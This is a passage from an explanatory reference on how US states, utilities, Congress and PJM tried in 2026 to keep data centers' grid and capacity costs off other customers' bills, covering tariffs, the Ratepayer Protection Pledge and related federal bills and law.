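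The minimum charge is weaker than it appears because a customer who gives three years' notice can cut its contracted capacity by 20% without a fee. A 500 MW data center could drop to 400 MW this way. Its minimum for transmission would then be 85% of 400 MW, or 340 MW, which is 68% of what it first asked Dominion to prepare for.

The order also contains some of the best official evidence on whether data centers had been paying the full cost of serving them. Dominion's cost study measured the company's 2024 return on each customer class, meaning what the class paid, after expenses, as a percentage of the value of the equipment serving it. Dominion earned 6.28% on the customers who will move into GS-5, the lowest return on any class except outdoor lighting, and 20.75% on the other large customers in their old class. For transmission alone, the returns were 3.01% and 22.41%.

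These figures support Martin and Peskoe's suspicion that ordinary rate formulas favored data centers, at least in Virginia. But they depend on how the study divides shared costs, and Virginia uses a different method to set its actual transmission rates. The return from data centers was also low but still positive, so the study does not show that other customers would have been better off without them.

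The commission responded by telling Dominion to propose alternative ways of dividing the cost of its power plants at its next rate review, in 2027, and new ways of dividing transmission costs in its next annual filing. Clean Virginia, which had taken part in the case, criticized the delay in *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025), noting that many households would pay more in the meantime. A typical residential bill was to rise by $11.24 a month in 2026 and another $2.36 in 2027, although the commission attributed rising costs partly to labor and materials. There is a case for waiting, since a new formula would shift large sums between customers and the commission wanted studies that others could replicate. But a minimum charge guarantees only that a data center pays most of the share the formula assigns it, so if that share is too small,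 even a strict minimum charge will collect too little.

### Which costs the two tariffs keep off other bills

Both tariffs deal mainly with stranded costs, and they should work well while the contracts last. If a data center never opens, its owner or the owner's guarantor still pays for most of the equipment. But this protection ends with the contract. In the earlier example of $400 million of equipment paid off over 40 years, $280 million would still be outstanding after AEP Ohio's 12-year contract and $260 million after Dominion's 14-year contract. Dominion keeps charging the minimum for as long as the customer stays, but a customer that leaves when its contract ends owes no exit fee.

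These terms don't cover many data centers. AEP Ohio exempted customers that had already signed contracts. According to the order, the utility had contracts for 4,400 MW of new demand in central Ohio by 2030, including about 4,000 MW for data centers, which are exempt unless they expand substantially. Dominion's contract length and collateral requirements apply only to customers who sign and begin service from January 2027. Its minimum charges also apply to earlier customers, but not to those it has served since before 2016.

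The tariffs only partly cover the cost of network upgrades. Ohio's commission pointed out, in defending the tariff there, that a data center that opens on schedule and uses as much power as it forecast pays the same transmission rates as any other large customer. If a new line costs more than those rates bring in, other customers make up the difference. The tariff closes one loophole by barring data centers from programs that base transmission charges on a customer's demand in one or a few peak hours.

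Two optional rates that charge large users the wholesale market price for generation posed another risk to Dominion's customers. If that price stayed below the standard rate, data centers would have a reason to switch, and those that did would stop paying their share of the cost of Dominion's power plants. The commission told Dominion to limit enrollment to the amount of energy and capacity it has to buy from the market anyway, but set no fixed cap.

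The largest gap is that minimum charges do not change the market price set in PJM's capacity auction. Dominion's minimum charge for generation also excludes what the utility pays for PJM capacity. A data center that contracted for 500 MW and used no power would pay toward Dominion's plants as if it used 300 MW, but its minimum charge would not cover any of the PJM capacity Dominion had bought for it.

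In Ohio, city-owned and cooperative utilities argued in AMP and Buckeye Power's *Joint Post-Hearing Brief* (2025) that neither settlement did enough to keep transmission costs from shifting to others. The commission declined to consider their proposal, saying it concerned wholesale effects outside the commission's power under state law. The commission is probably right about the law, but this means that bills can still rise even when a state approves a strict tariff and fully enforces it.

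Ohio later closed a smaller gap in how households buy power. Customers who don't choose a supplier get a default service that AEP Ohio buys at auction. If a huge data center suddenly joined that group, the utility would have to buy far more power and could pass the extra cost to everyone in it. The 2025 order left this issue for another case. On 5 August 2026, PUCO (2026) announced that a data center returning to default service must give 180 days' notice. AEP Ohio will then buy power for it separately, through its own auction or on the spot market, and charge it the entire cost. Households no longer share the cost of that purchase, but the data center's demand still pushes up the regional price that both pay.

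The commission's chair, Jenifer French, said the order built on the pledge's commitments and Ohio's earlier tariffs. The pledge may have helped politically, but it is unlikely to have started the process. Ohio numbers its cases in order, and this was number 113 of 2026, so it probably opened in the first weeks of the year, before companies signed the pledge in March. In April the commission had also approved a minimum monthly charge for AEP Ohio's new data center customers. WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026) reports that the same decision let the utility raise $11 million more from its basic distribution rates, though it had requested $97 million.

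### How many states have such tariffs

The fullest count comes from a database that the Smart Electric Power Alliance, a nonprofit, runs with the NC Clean Energy Technology Center at North Carolina State University. On 31 March 2026 it held 77 tariffs and service rules from 60 utilities, according to the center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* (2026). Regulators had approved 51 of them and were still considering 26. Utility Dive puts the 77 in 36 states. The total was probably higher by December. Beer and colleagues counted more narrowly and found at least 38 new large-load tariffs since 2018, 30 of them in 2025 and 2026.

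Regulators approved 14 of the database's tariffs between 2018 and 2024 and another 29 in 2025. These 43 are more than four fifths of the tariffs approved by the end of March 2026, and they cannot have resulted from the draft or the pledge because they came first. NCSL also lists state laws from 2025 in Maryland, Oregon, Minnesota and Utah, and one from 2026 in Idaho. When the House passed its bill telling states to consider such rules, analysts at ClearView Energy Partners said it would "largely reinforce" a change already under way (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

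Experts told Utility Dive that it was too soon to say how well the tariffs work, and that power markets and utility planning would probably need broader reform. Most of the contracts are only a year or two old, and exit fees are not really tested until a large customer tries to leave.

### Florida, New York and Texas

Three of the largest states went beyond tariffs, each in a different direction. *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026) reports that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, signed a law in May 2026 that he said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs to homes and small businesses. That promise is broader than the draft compact's, which covered only residential prices. It should also be easier to keep in Florida than in Ohio, because Florida's big utilities own most of their power plants and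 don't pay into a regional capacity auction. Regulators will still have to decide which costs belong to data centers.

On 14 July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed Executive Order 62, which Boak and Daly describe as a one-year ban on building large data centers. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the order works more narrowly, by pausing certain state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers while the state studies their environmental impact and writes broader rules. The pause temporarily keeps new demand off the grid but does not assign costs. The state was working on electricity rates separately.

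Texas had acted first with Senate Bill 6, a June 2025 law that makes customers of 75 MW or more pay to connect to the grid and allows their power to be cut in emergencies. The state's utility commission can set a lower threshold, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. The law makes curtailment compulsory, whereas the draft left it optional and the pledge dropped it, so planners might eventually build less.

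On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott also told the commission and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to audit the data centers waiting to connect. The audit is meant to verify the projects and gather information on their owners, power supply, water use and tax incentives. Separating real projects from speculative ones could save ratepayers a good deal of money.

### The fight in California

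In 2025, California tried and failed to set a separate electricity rate for data centers. By the time the bill became law, it only required the California Public Utilities Commission to study the question. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer at the consumer group The Utility Reform Network (TURN), called it "toothless" because the commission could already study the issue on its own, according to LAist.

State senator Steve Padilla, a critic of the White House agreement, tried again in 2026 with Senate Bill 886. The bill would require the commission to create a tariff covering the transmission, distribution and generation costs of data centers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *SB 886* (2026). The Senate passed it 28 to 8 and sent it to the Assembly.

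On 23 July, the day the White House expanded the pledge, Freedman told Boak and Daly that the companies signing it were "simultaneously opposing efforts at the state level to force them to deliver". Their article does not name a bill, but Freedman must have had SB 886 in mind at least in part. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla had announced that TURN was a co-sponsor of Padilla's package, so Freedman was speaking as a campaigner for TURN's own bill.

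In August, Freedman said in Comstock's *Polls show voters are turning sharply against data centers* that the strongest opponents were the Data Center Coalition, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the California Chamber of Commerce, and called them proxies for the technology companies. This charge is weaker than the first, because a trade group speaks for many members and its opposition doesn't prove that Google or Microsoft wanted the bill to fail. The Ohio case is better evidence about the companies themselves, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google signed the looser settlement there. But they signed it in 2024, well before the pledge, and it included binding minimum charges.

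The industry responded in California much as it did in Ohio. Technology and business groups said the bills unfairly singled out data centers and could discourage companies from building in the state, according to Miller (2026), in *Calif. legislature sends data center bills to governor*. The concern about discouraging construction is plausible, since a developer can often choose another state. But if a project is profitable only when other customers pay part of its costs, losing it may leave those customers better off.

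Lawmakers announced a compromise on 28 August, with Governor Gavin Newsom taking part, and both houses passed the final bills three days later, on the last day of the session. SB 886, which TURN supported, passed 28 to 10 in the Senate and 49 to 7 in the Assembly, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Newsom signed it on 21 September together with SB 887, Padilla's bill on environmental protections (KESQ, *State Senator says new data center laws will protect consumers*, 2026). CalMatters' *Newsom clamps down on California data centers* (2026) reports that they were among seven data center bills he signed, a reversal after earlier vetoes.

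On paper, the California package goes further than either Ohio or Virginia. Pillsbury says it makes data centers responsible for the grid upgrades their connections trigger, and protects other customers if a project grows too slowly or leaves early. Developers must disclose whether they have asked other utilities to serve the same data center, which should reduce double counting. A companion measure, Assembly Bill 2383, also deals with the extra cost of generation. A data center can reduce the amount it owes for generation by installing its own zero-emission supply, but only to the extent that the supply meets its needs.

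How much protection this gives depends on the state commission, which must still decide which data centers are large enough to qualify and how to calculate the cost of serving them. Until then, utilities can sign interim agreements, so the first data centers affected by the new laws may connect before permanent rates exist.

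## The July 2026 expansion of the pledge and the bill in Congress

Trump gathered governors and executives at the Environmental Protection Agency on 23 July 2026 to expand the pledge, while California's legislature was still working on its data center bills. Only seven companies had signed in March, all of which buy power. The new signatories included companies that sell power, developers that lease data centers to others, and politicians with influence over state rules.

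Trump again promised that bills would come down, saying the companies would have surplus electricity to put into the grid. Boak and Daly wrote that the data centers' own generation might not outweigh rising demand, and cited an analysis by the consultancy ICF showing that this demand could raise monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030. Trump also told the signatories "you have to convince your community" to accept data centers, which isn't part of the pledge.

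### Who signed

Three published counts of the signatories agree except for a difference of two developers. The White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* refers to "more than 200 additional" utilities, developers, cooperatives and states. By Boak and Daly's count, at least 187 companies signed, of which 55 were utilities and 27 were developers, along with 23 governors. That makes at least 210 signatories, or at least 203 new ones if the 187 companies include the seven from March. The trade publication MeriTalk counts 23 governors, 29 developers and more than 150 "electricity sellers". That last group probably combines utilities and cooperatives, since 160 of Boak and Daly's 187 companies are not developers.

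The total had apparently grown by September. Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026) mentions over 300 utilities, cooperatives, hyperscalers and others but does not explain the higher figure.

The utilities include some of the country's largest, such as NextEra Energy, Duke Energy, Southern Company, Pacific Gas & Electric and American Electric Power, the parent of AEP Ohio. The developers include Equinix and Digital Realty, which rent data center space to other companies. Their signatures partly make up for the loss of the draft's term on leased data centers, because these landlords have made the promise themselves, though landlords that did not sign have not.

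The White House copy of the pledge names 23 governors, all Republicans. Only four of them govern states in PJM's territory (Indiana, Ohio, Tennessee and West Virginia). Of the six PJM states where residential rates had risen faster than the national average, only Ohio is on the list. The list omits Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centers, and Florida, whose Republican governor had signed a state law on the subject in May.

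### What a governor or a utility can do that a technology company cannot

The governors signed an addendum rather than the five points themselves, promising to implement the pledge's principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions". The qualification is sensible because governors do not buy power or set rates. But a governor who does nothing can say that nothing more was possible, so the promise is almost impossible to break.

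A technology company can commit only itself, but a utility can ask its state commission for a tariff that applies to every data center it serves, including those whose owners never signed the pledge. The utility also decides what to put in its contracts and when to start building for a customer who may not come. In March, the technology companies promised to negotiate separate rates with utilities that had made no such pledge. After July, both the companies and the utilities in much of the country were on record as wanting data centers to pay.

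Utilities still have the incentive that Martin and Peskoe describe, since they earn a return on what they build and want to attract large customers. Signing the pledge doesn't change that, but consumer advocates can quote it when a utility proposes a discount.

Governors can sign or veto legislation, direct state agencies and, in many states, choose the utility commissioners. They can also affect things that the pledge leaves out, such as state tax exemptions and water permits. Governors have less say over rates in Georgia and Louisiana, where voters elect the commissioners, and in Nebraska, where utilities are publicly owned, than in Ohio.

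Whether a governor signed the pledge is a poor indicator of whether they acted on data centers. Texas, Ohio, Utah and Idaho already had laws or tariffs for large loads when their governors signed. Eleven days after the ceremony, Governor Abbott of Texas ordered the audit of data centers waiting to connect, a step a governor can take alone. The governors of New York, Florida and California did not sign, but they also used their powers over data centers in 2026.

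### What it means to "cover" 80% of the power

The White House claims in its release that the pledge covers 80% of the electricity delivered to American homes and businesses, and that it protects 263 million people "when a data center is built nearby". It does not explain how it calculated these figures. Since 263 million is a little over three quarters of the US population, both figures probably come from adding up the customers of the utilities that signed.

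If so, the 80% measures the signatories' size, not the share of data centers that pay their full costs or the share of households with an enforceable protection. A utility with no data centers adds as much to the total as an equally large one with dozens. A utility also counts from the day it signs, even if its commission has never approved a rate for large loads.

The word "nearby" is also misleading. AEP Ohio's customers presumably count as protected because its parent company signed the pledge. But they still pay a PJM capacity price that rises with demand from data centers in other states, which no promise by their own utility can prevent.

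If every signatory proposed a strong tariff and every commission approved it, most American ratepayers would be much better protected against stranded costs. The 80% figure is best understood as the most the pledge could achieve through these utilities until more sign.

The release also cites seven agreements as evidence that the pledge is "already delivering real relief". In Indiana, for example, customers of the utility NiSource are due to get back at least $1.4 billion over 15 years, or about $93 million a year, from its deals with Amazon and Alphabet. That could be a real benefit, but it is a forecast that depends on contracts between particular companies, and the release does not show that the pledge led to those contracts. In Louisiana, Meta will pay all the costs "to connect" its data center, a narrower commitment than the pledge because those costs need not include upgrades elsewhere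 on the grid.

### North Carolina's demand that Duke make its promise binding

Immediately after Duke Energy signed the pledge, two Democrats in its home state of North Carolina, Governor Josh Stein and Attorney General Jeff Jackson, asked it to make the same promise to the state's Utilities Commission, according to McLaughlin (2026), in *NC leaders push Duke Energy*. Both agreed with what Duke had promised, but Jackson said that "a promise in Washington doesn't lower a power bill in North Carolina". Stein called for a "legally binding large-load tariff to charge data centers their full freight".

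Duke's spokesperson, Jeff Brooks, replied that the pledge matched the company's longstanding commitment to protect customers, but he did not directly answer the demand for a tariff. Duke had announced a framework that day, Customer Protection Plus, under which data centers would make long-term commitments, pay their connection costs and provide financial protection in case they cancel or shrink a project. Large-load tariffs usually include these terms, but a company needs the commission's approval to change a tariff and can change its own framework without it.

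The exchange came during two rate cases. Earlier that week Duke Energy Carolinas, one of Duke's two utilities in the state, had agreed to a settlement with several parties, including the commission's Public Staff, which represents consumers. Duke described it as an average increase of 3.7% a year for two years, or about 7.5% in total. Jackson's office calculated that residential rates would rise by about 9.5%. Both figures can be right because Duke's average includes industrial customers. If residential rates rise by more than the average, rates for other customers as a group rise by less. This difference shows why a household in North Carolina might not feel protected by the pledge, but it doesn't prove that costs were shifted to households, because the cost of serving each group may have changed.

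The settlement also gave Stein and Jackson part of what they wanted by requiring Duke to join a fast-track proceeding to develop new rates for data centers and other large users. Jackson had refused to sign because he thought the increase was too high. The commission still had to approve the deal, whose rates were due to begin on 1 January 2027.

The state could not enforce the voluntary pledge, but Jackson said regulators now had a commitment they could press Duke to formalize. They had reason to want it in writing, because Duke had earlier planned to recover a $325 million discount from its other customers.

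### What the bill would require

On 18 June, Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced the Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie, Chairman Latta, and Rep. Evans on the Introduction*, the committee's Republican leaders presented the bill as codifying the principles behind the pledge. The bill concentrates on who pays for new equipment and leaves out the parts of the pledge on local jobs and backup generators.

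The bill would amend the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, usually called PURPA. One section of that law lists standards that state commissions must consider for the utilities they regulate, such as one from 2021 on charging electric cars. The list has 21 entries, and the bill would add a 22nd. The committee's version, in U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), has two main parts:

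- A data center's rate must be designed to recover the "full, incremental cost" of any generation, transmission or distribution upgrade necessary to serve it, even if it ends its contract or stops buying power.
- Before a utility makes such an upgrade, it must require the data center to provide financial assurances or contributions to cover the cost.

This wording is stricter than the pledge's. It refers to the full cost of upgrades, while the pledge promises only "adequate" network costs. It would have the utility secure the money before starting work, which addresses projects canceled partway through construction. It would also protect shops and farms as well as households.

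"Incremental" means the cost beyond what the utility would have spent anyway. If a town needs a $40 million substation for its own growth, and a data center makes the utility build a $100 million one instead, the incremental cost is $60 million. If the town needed no substation, the incremental cost is the full $100 million, even if other customers later use some of the spare capacity. The bill has no formula for dividing the cost of a regional line that serves several customers.

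The standard would matter most when a data center never arrives. In the worked example at the start of this reference, a utility spends $48 million a year on shared equipment for a 500 MW data center. If the data center arrives in full, the company already pays $95 million a year under the ordinary formula, well above the incremental cost, so the standard would change nothing. If it never arrives, the ordinary formula collects nothing and other customers owe the $48 million, which the company would owe under the standard. In either case, the standard would not cover the extra $182.5 million that other customers pay when the data center's demand raises the capacity price, because a higher market price is not an upgrade.

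### Which data centers count

The committee's version defines a large-load customer as a non-residential consumer that needs electricity mainly for computing and data storage and has a peak demand of at least 100 MW at a single site or campus. Two 60 MW data centers would therefore count only if they shared a site or campus. AEP Ohio's tariff and Dominion's new rate class both start at 25 MW, so the bill would miss many data centers that those rules cover. The bill would apply only to customers that request or sign a contract after it becomes law.

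The definition depends on who contracts for the power, so it would include a landlord that buys electricity for its tenants. The bill would therefore deal with leased data centers better than the pledge does.

The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) covered any non-residential customer of 100 MW or more, such as a steel mill or an aluminum smelter. Committee leaders narrowed the bill to data centers just before the committee took it up on 20 July. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *House Panel Narrows Bill To Protect Ratepayers From Data Center Hikes*, which summarizes E&E News' reporting, Google and Microsoft had backed the bill, and the change could annoy technology companies and invite lawsuits.

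The Data Center Coalition objected that the new version left ordinary Americans exposed to the costs of growth in other industries, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*. The objection has some merit, because a smelter that closes early can strand the same equipment as a data center. The best answer is the one Ohio's commission gave to a similar complaint. It said that data centers were asking for far more power than anyone else and that a single industry's plans might all fail together. States could also apply the same rule to other large customers.

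### Why a state could say no

A commission would have to begin considering the standard or set a hearing date within one year of the bill's enactment, and decide within two years of enactment. City-owned utilities and cooperatives that no commission regulates would have to follow the same process themselves. If the bill had become law in September 2026, the last decisions would have been due in September 2028.

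No state would have to adopt the standard. PURPA requires a state commission to hold a public hearing, decide whether a standard is appropriate, and give its reasons in writing if it declines to adopt one. This reflects the states' control over retail rates. The Supreme Court upheld this part of PURPA in 1982 after Mississippi challenged the law, relying on the fact that states only had to consider the standards.

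Many states would not have to do anything further, because the bill exempts any utility for which the state has already adopted a comparable standard, held a proceeding to consider one, or seen its legislature vote on one. The last two exemptions apply whatever the result, so a state that had considered such a rule and rejected it would still qualify. Ohio, Virginia and California could probably all claim an exemption for their largest utilities. The bill would have the most effect in states that had taken none of these steps, and the number of such states was shrinking by 2026.

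In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce*, Evans said the legislation "ensures" that companies pay for the infrastructure they require. But his office's summary more accurately lists what the bill "recommends".

Requiring commissions to consider the standard would still have some value, because Martin and Peskoe found that commissions gave many data center contracts little scrutiny. A public hearing with a deadline and a written decision would give consumer advocates a chance to argue for the standard, and a commission would find it hard to justify in writing why a data center should not pay for its own substation.

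### From a unanimous committee to a blocked vote

The committee approved the bill unanimously on 21 July, two days before Trump expanded the pledge. Davidson (2026) reported in *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* that the late changes were by then drawing industry opposition. Some Democrats who voted for the bill thought it was too weak. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, called its data center bills "a good start" that did not go far enough and suggested the country might need a moratorium if Congress failed to act, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*.

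Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, had introduced a separate Senate bill with the same name, S. 5028, on 16 July (U.S. Senate, *Ratepayer Protection Act*, 2026). Its text is nearly identical to the House committee's version, with the same 100 MW threshold, standard, deadlines and exemptions. The Senate never voted on it. Husted instead tried to get the Senate to pass the House bill, which would have sent it straight to the president.

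The House passed H.R. 9340 on 16 September by 417 to 3, on what members expected to be their last day in Washington before the midterm elections. Leaders used a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*. ABC News' *House passes bill aimed at addressing impact of data centers* (2026) reported that supporters called the bill a "modest first start". It also cited a poll in which nearly two thirds of Americans were extremely or very concerned about data centers' effect on energy prices, which helps explain why so few members voted no.

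The next day Husted asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, objected and asked the Senate to pass his own mandatory bill. Ohio's other Republican senator, Bernie Moreno, objected to Heinrich's request.

On 30 September Republican leaders tried again with a vote on whether to begin debate. The motion needed 60 votes and failed, 57 to 43. Four Democrats voted in favor: Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock. According to Howland, ClearView Energy Partners had said the Senate was unlikely to pass the bill before the elections.

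### "Toothless" or "common sense"

Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the bill "common sense" and said it was hard to see any reason to block it except to deny Republicans an election-year win. Husted said it was "the only path that we can take today that will lower electricity prices". Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) also quotes Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, who called the bill "toothless" and said Democrats wanted to make data centers pay "by law, not by suggestion or hope or whim".

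Schumer's description of the bill was largely correct, since a state could consider the standard, reject it and still comply fully. Husted's was not, because nothing in the bill would lower the price of electricity. At best, it would stop one kind of cost from raising other customers' bills in states that adopted the standard.

The House vote gave Thune a better argument. Nearly every House Democrat had supported the bill as a first step, and passing a weak bill does not usually prevent Congress from passing a stronger one later. Democrats could answer that this one might, because members who had voted for the Ratepayer Protection Act could tell voters the problem was solved. Both sides also had to consider the election, since Husted and Evans were among the most vulnerable Republicans in their chambers and a signed law would have helped them.

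### The mandatory alternatives

Heinrich's bill, the GRID Savings Act, would rely on FERC instead of the states. According to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's one-page summary, *GRID Savings Act*, FERC would have to write clear rules on which upgrades very large new users need and what they must pay for. Companies could fund the upgrades themselves and receive reliable transmission service in return.

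Heinrich's Senate bill would bind companies, while states could ignore the House standard, but the Senate bill is narrower. According to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat’s answer to Trump’s ratepayer protection pledge*, it covers only transmission, while the House standard also covers power plants and local distribution and applies to smaller data centers. The article adds that Heinrich's approach would reopen difficult questions about where FERC's authority ends.

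Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and Representative Paul Tonko of New York, both Democrats, had a more ambitious plan, the Power for the People Act. *Section by Section for Power for the People Act*, from Tonko's office, describes a FERC rule making data centers pay for the local transmission upgrades they require. The bill would also create separate queues for data centers and let grid operators delay or refuse connections that threatened reliability or affordability. Keeping data centers off the grid would address market prices in a way the House bill does not, since a data center that cannot connect does not raise the capacity price. However, the plan only directs states to consider separate rates for data centers, under the same section of PURPA that the House bill uses.

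*Spotlight BYOG* (2026), by the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group, lists two more Democratic bills, one co-sponsored by Castor, along with Hawley and Blumenthal's GRID Act, the bipartisan proposal to move new data centers off the grid. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium.

### The law Trump signed in December

While the House bill was still stalled, Congress passed a different law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which makes some of these costs mandatory. The law grew out of a deal to speed up permits for energy projects, which senators from both parties announced on 30 September, the day of the failed vote, as PBS News' *Senate reaches bipartisan deal on permitting bill* (2026) reported. Heinrich was one of the four senators who presented the deal.

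Republicans did badly in the November midterm elections, and anger over data centers and electricity prices contributed to the Democrats' gains, according to ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). The Senate passed the act on 19 November by 62 to 33. Fifteen Democrats, including Schumer, voted for it, and Hawley was one of two Republicans who voted against it. The House passed it on 1 December by 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favor, and Trump signed it on 3 December.

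Most of the act concerns permits for pipelines, power lines, solar farms and other projects. News reports describe its data center terms differently. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, writes that the act is designed to force developers to pay for their own power. Associated Press' *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays* (2026) says that new AI data centers must cover added electricity costs.

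The most specific account, from the small news site EconoTimes, is narrower. According to *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026), the act requires eligible data centers and cryptocurrency mines to pay all the transmission costs assigned to them. Utilities must obtain financial guarantees or other funding before they build or upgrade anything for such a customer, and a customer that ends its contract may still owe its share. FERC has 90 days to propose rules, so they would be due in early March 2027.

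| Measure | Who sets the rule | Costs covered | Must data centers comply? | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340) | State commissions, and utilities they don't regulate | Generation, transmission and distribution upgrades | Only where a state or utility adopts it | Passed the House, fell short in the Senate |
| GRID Savings Act | FERC | Transmission upgrades | Yes | Moreno objected to quick passage |
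| Power for the People Act | FERC and states | Local transmission, plus rates that states would consider | Partly | Not law |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | FERC | Assigned transmission costs, according to EconoTimes | Yes | Law since 3 December |

If EconoTimes is right, the act resembles Heinrich's bill more than the House's. It is also the first federal statute to make a version of the draft's transmission term binding.

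How much the act protects households depends on the meaning of "assigned". If FERC's rules assign a data center only the cost of the line to its building and the nearest substation, the act will add little to what large customers often pay already. If the rules also assign it the cost of upgrades elsewhere in the region, they could take billions of dollars off other customers' bills. EconoTimes also reports that utilities cannot charge other customers additional retail costs tied to these data centers. Read literally, that might include higher capacity prices, but the article then describes the provision as a rule about transmission. A broad reading would also have FERC regulating retail rates, which the states control, and would probably be challenged in court.

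The rest of the act could affect electricity bills more than its data center terms do. Faster permits for power plants and transmission lines would add supply, which lowers market prices, but they could also bring more data centers sooner. Before the Senate vote, opponents feared that the act would accelerate the data center boom (Lavelle, 2026, *Data Center Impact Hotly Contested in Federal Permitting Fight*). After the signing, people in Loudoun County, Virginia, and Senator Tim Kaine raised concerns about data center growth and utility costs (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Trump signs energy permitting overhaul into law*). Whether prices rise or fall will depend largely on whether the power infrastructure or the data centers get built faster.

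According to EconoTimes, the act leaves out the cost of new power plants and local distribution lines, which states mostly control. The House standard would cover that cost, so the act does not make the House bill redundant. But the bill will expire when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first. If it expires, its supporters would have to start again in a Congress where Democrats who want mandatory rules will have more votes.

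## Cost and reliability rules on the PJM grid, January to December 2026

The act Trump signed in December and the bill that stalled in the Senate both deal mainly with the cost of equipment. In PJM, whose territory has about 67 million people according to Utility Dive, data centers have probably cost other customers more by raising capacity prices than by requiring new equipment. This makes PJM the hardest test of the draft's promise to keep data centers from raising household prices, because its auctions pass the effect of new demand on to customers in every state it serves.

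### Prices at the cap and a growing shortage

According to Energy Central's *A Freezing Summer in Valley Forge?*, PJM's capacity price rose from $29 to $270 per megawatt-day, then to $329.17 for 2026/27, the most that FERC allowed. The 2027/28 auction also hit the cap, at about $333, and left PJM with a reserve margin (the amount by which supply exceeds expected peak demand) of 14.8%, below its 20% target.

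PJM's July 2026 capacity auction for 2028/29 hit the $325 price cap across the whole region and still fell 6,831 MW short (the newsletter ElectronEconomics, 2026). FERC's chair, Laura Swett, said the result added to existing "alarm bells" (Howland, *PJM capacity auction results compound ‘alarm bells’*, 2026).

For a household that draws 2 kilowatts at the system's busiest hour, capacity costs about $21 a year at the $29 price and $237 at the $325 price, before adding the household's share of the reserve. Some households don't pay the difference because their utilities own enough power plants to offset it.

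Without the cap, the increase would have been larger, and the July price could have reached $555 per MW-day. On the 134,311 MW that PJM bought for 2026/27, the extra $230 would have added about $11 billion a year. The cap has therefore probably done more to limit household bills in PJM than any company's promise. In April, FERC agreed to extend the cap, along with a price floor, while PJM worked on broader reforms. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026), PJM argued that capped prices would still encourage existing plants to stay open.

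But a price cap doesn't add supply. Once the price reaches the cap, another data center can't push the price higher, so the shortage grows and the region has less in reserve on the hottest days. A price that keeps old plants open may also be too low to pay for new ones.

### How the market monitor estimates the data center share

PJM's market monitor estimates that data centers added $23 billion to the cost of three capacity auctions. To get this figure, it reruns each auction in a computer model without data center demand, keeping the power plants' offers and the rules the same, and compares the total cost with what customers actually owe.

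Suppose PJM buys 130,000 MW at $300 per megawatt-day, and in the model it would have bought 120,000 MW at $200 without data centers. The monitor would attribute about $5.5 billion a year to data centers. Of that, $1.1 billion pays for the data centers' own capacity, and $4.4 billion is the extra that everyone else pays because the price is higher. Other customers therefore probably bear most of the $23 billion, but not all of it.

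The method is a reasonable way to isolate one cause, but it assumes that nothing else would have changed. Without data centers, lower prices might have led some old plants to close, which would have pushed prices partway back up. The estimate also depends on forecasts, because PJM buys capacity for data centers that utilities expect as well as for those already running.

Argus Media reported the $23 billion as 40% of the total cost of the three auctions, which doesn't fit the auction prices. The 2026/27 auction alone cost about $16 billion. Three auctions of that size would cost $48 billion, and $23 billion is nearly half of that. The 40% figure may apply only to the latest auction.

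### The January Statement of Principles

In January 2026, about three weeks before Politico reported the draft, the White House National Energy Dominance Council and the governors of PJM's 13 states published a Statement of Principles. They called on PJM to hold an emergency auction in which data center developers would contract for new power supplies, according to Utility Dive. E&E News' *FERC presses on with closely watched data center rulemaking* reported that utilities and other power companies doubted such an auction was feasible.

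PJM's board published its own plan for a one-time purchase of new capacity, called the Reliability Backstop Procurement. It would charge utilities and other load-serving entities, the companies that buy power on behalf of customers. If a data center fails, a developer that signed a contract for a power plant would owe the money itself, but a utility that owes it may pass the cost on to its other customers.

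PJM had a legal reason for its choice. Paula Conboy, who chairs its board, wrote in July that PJM has no authority to assign retail costs to individual data centers and that "state action will be essential" (quoted in Aton's *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, 2026). PJM therefore needed help from the governors who signed the Statement to finish what they had asked it to do.

### How the one-time purchase would work

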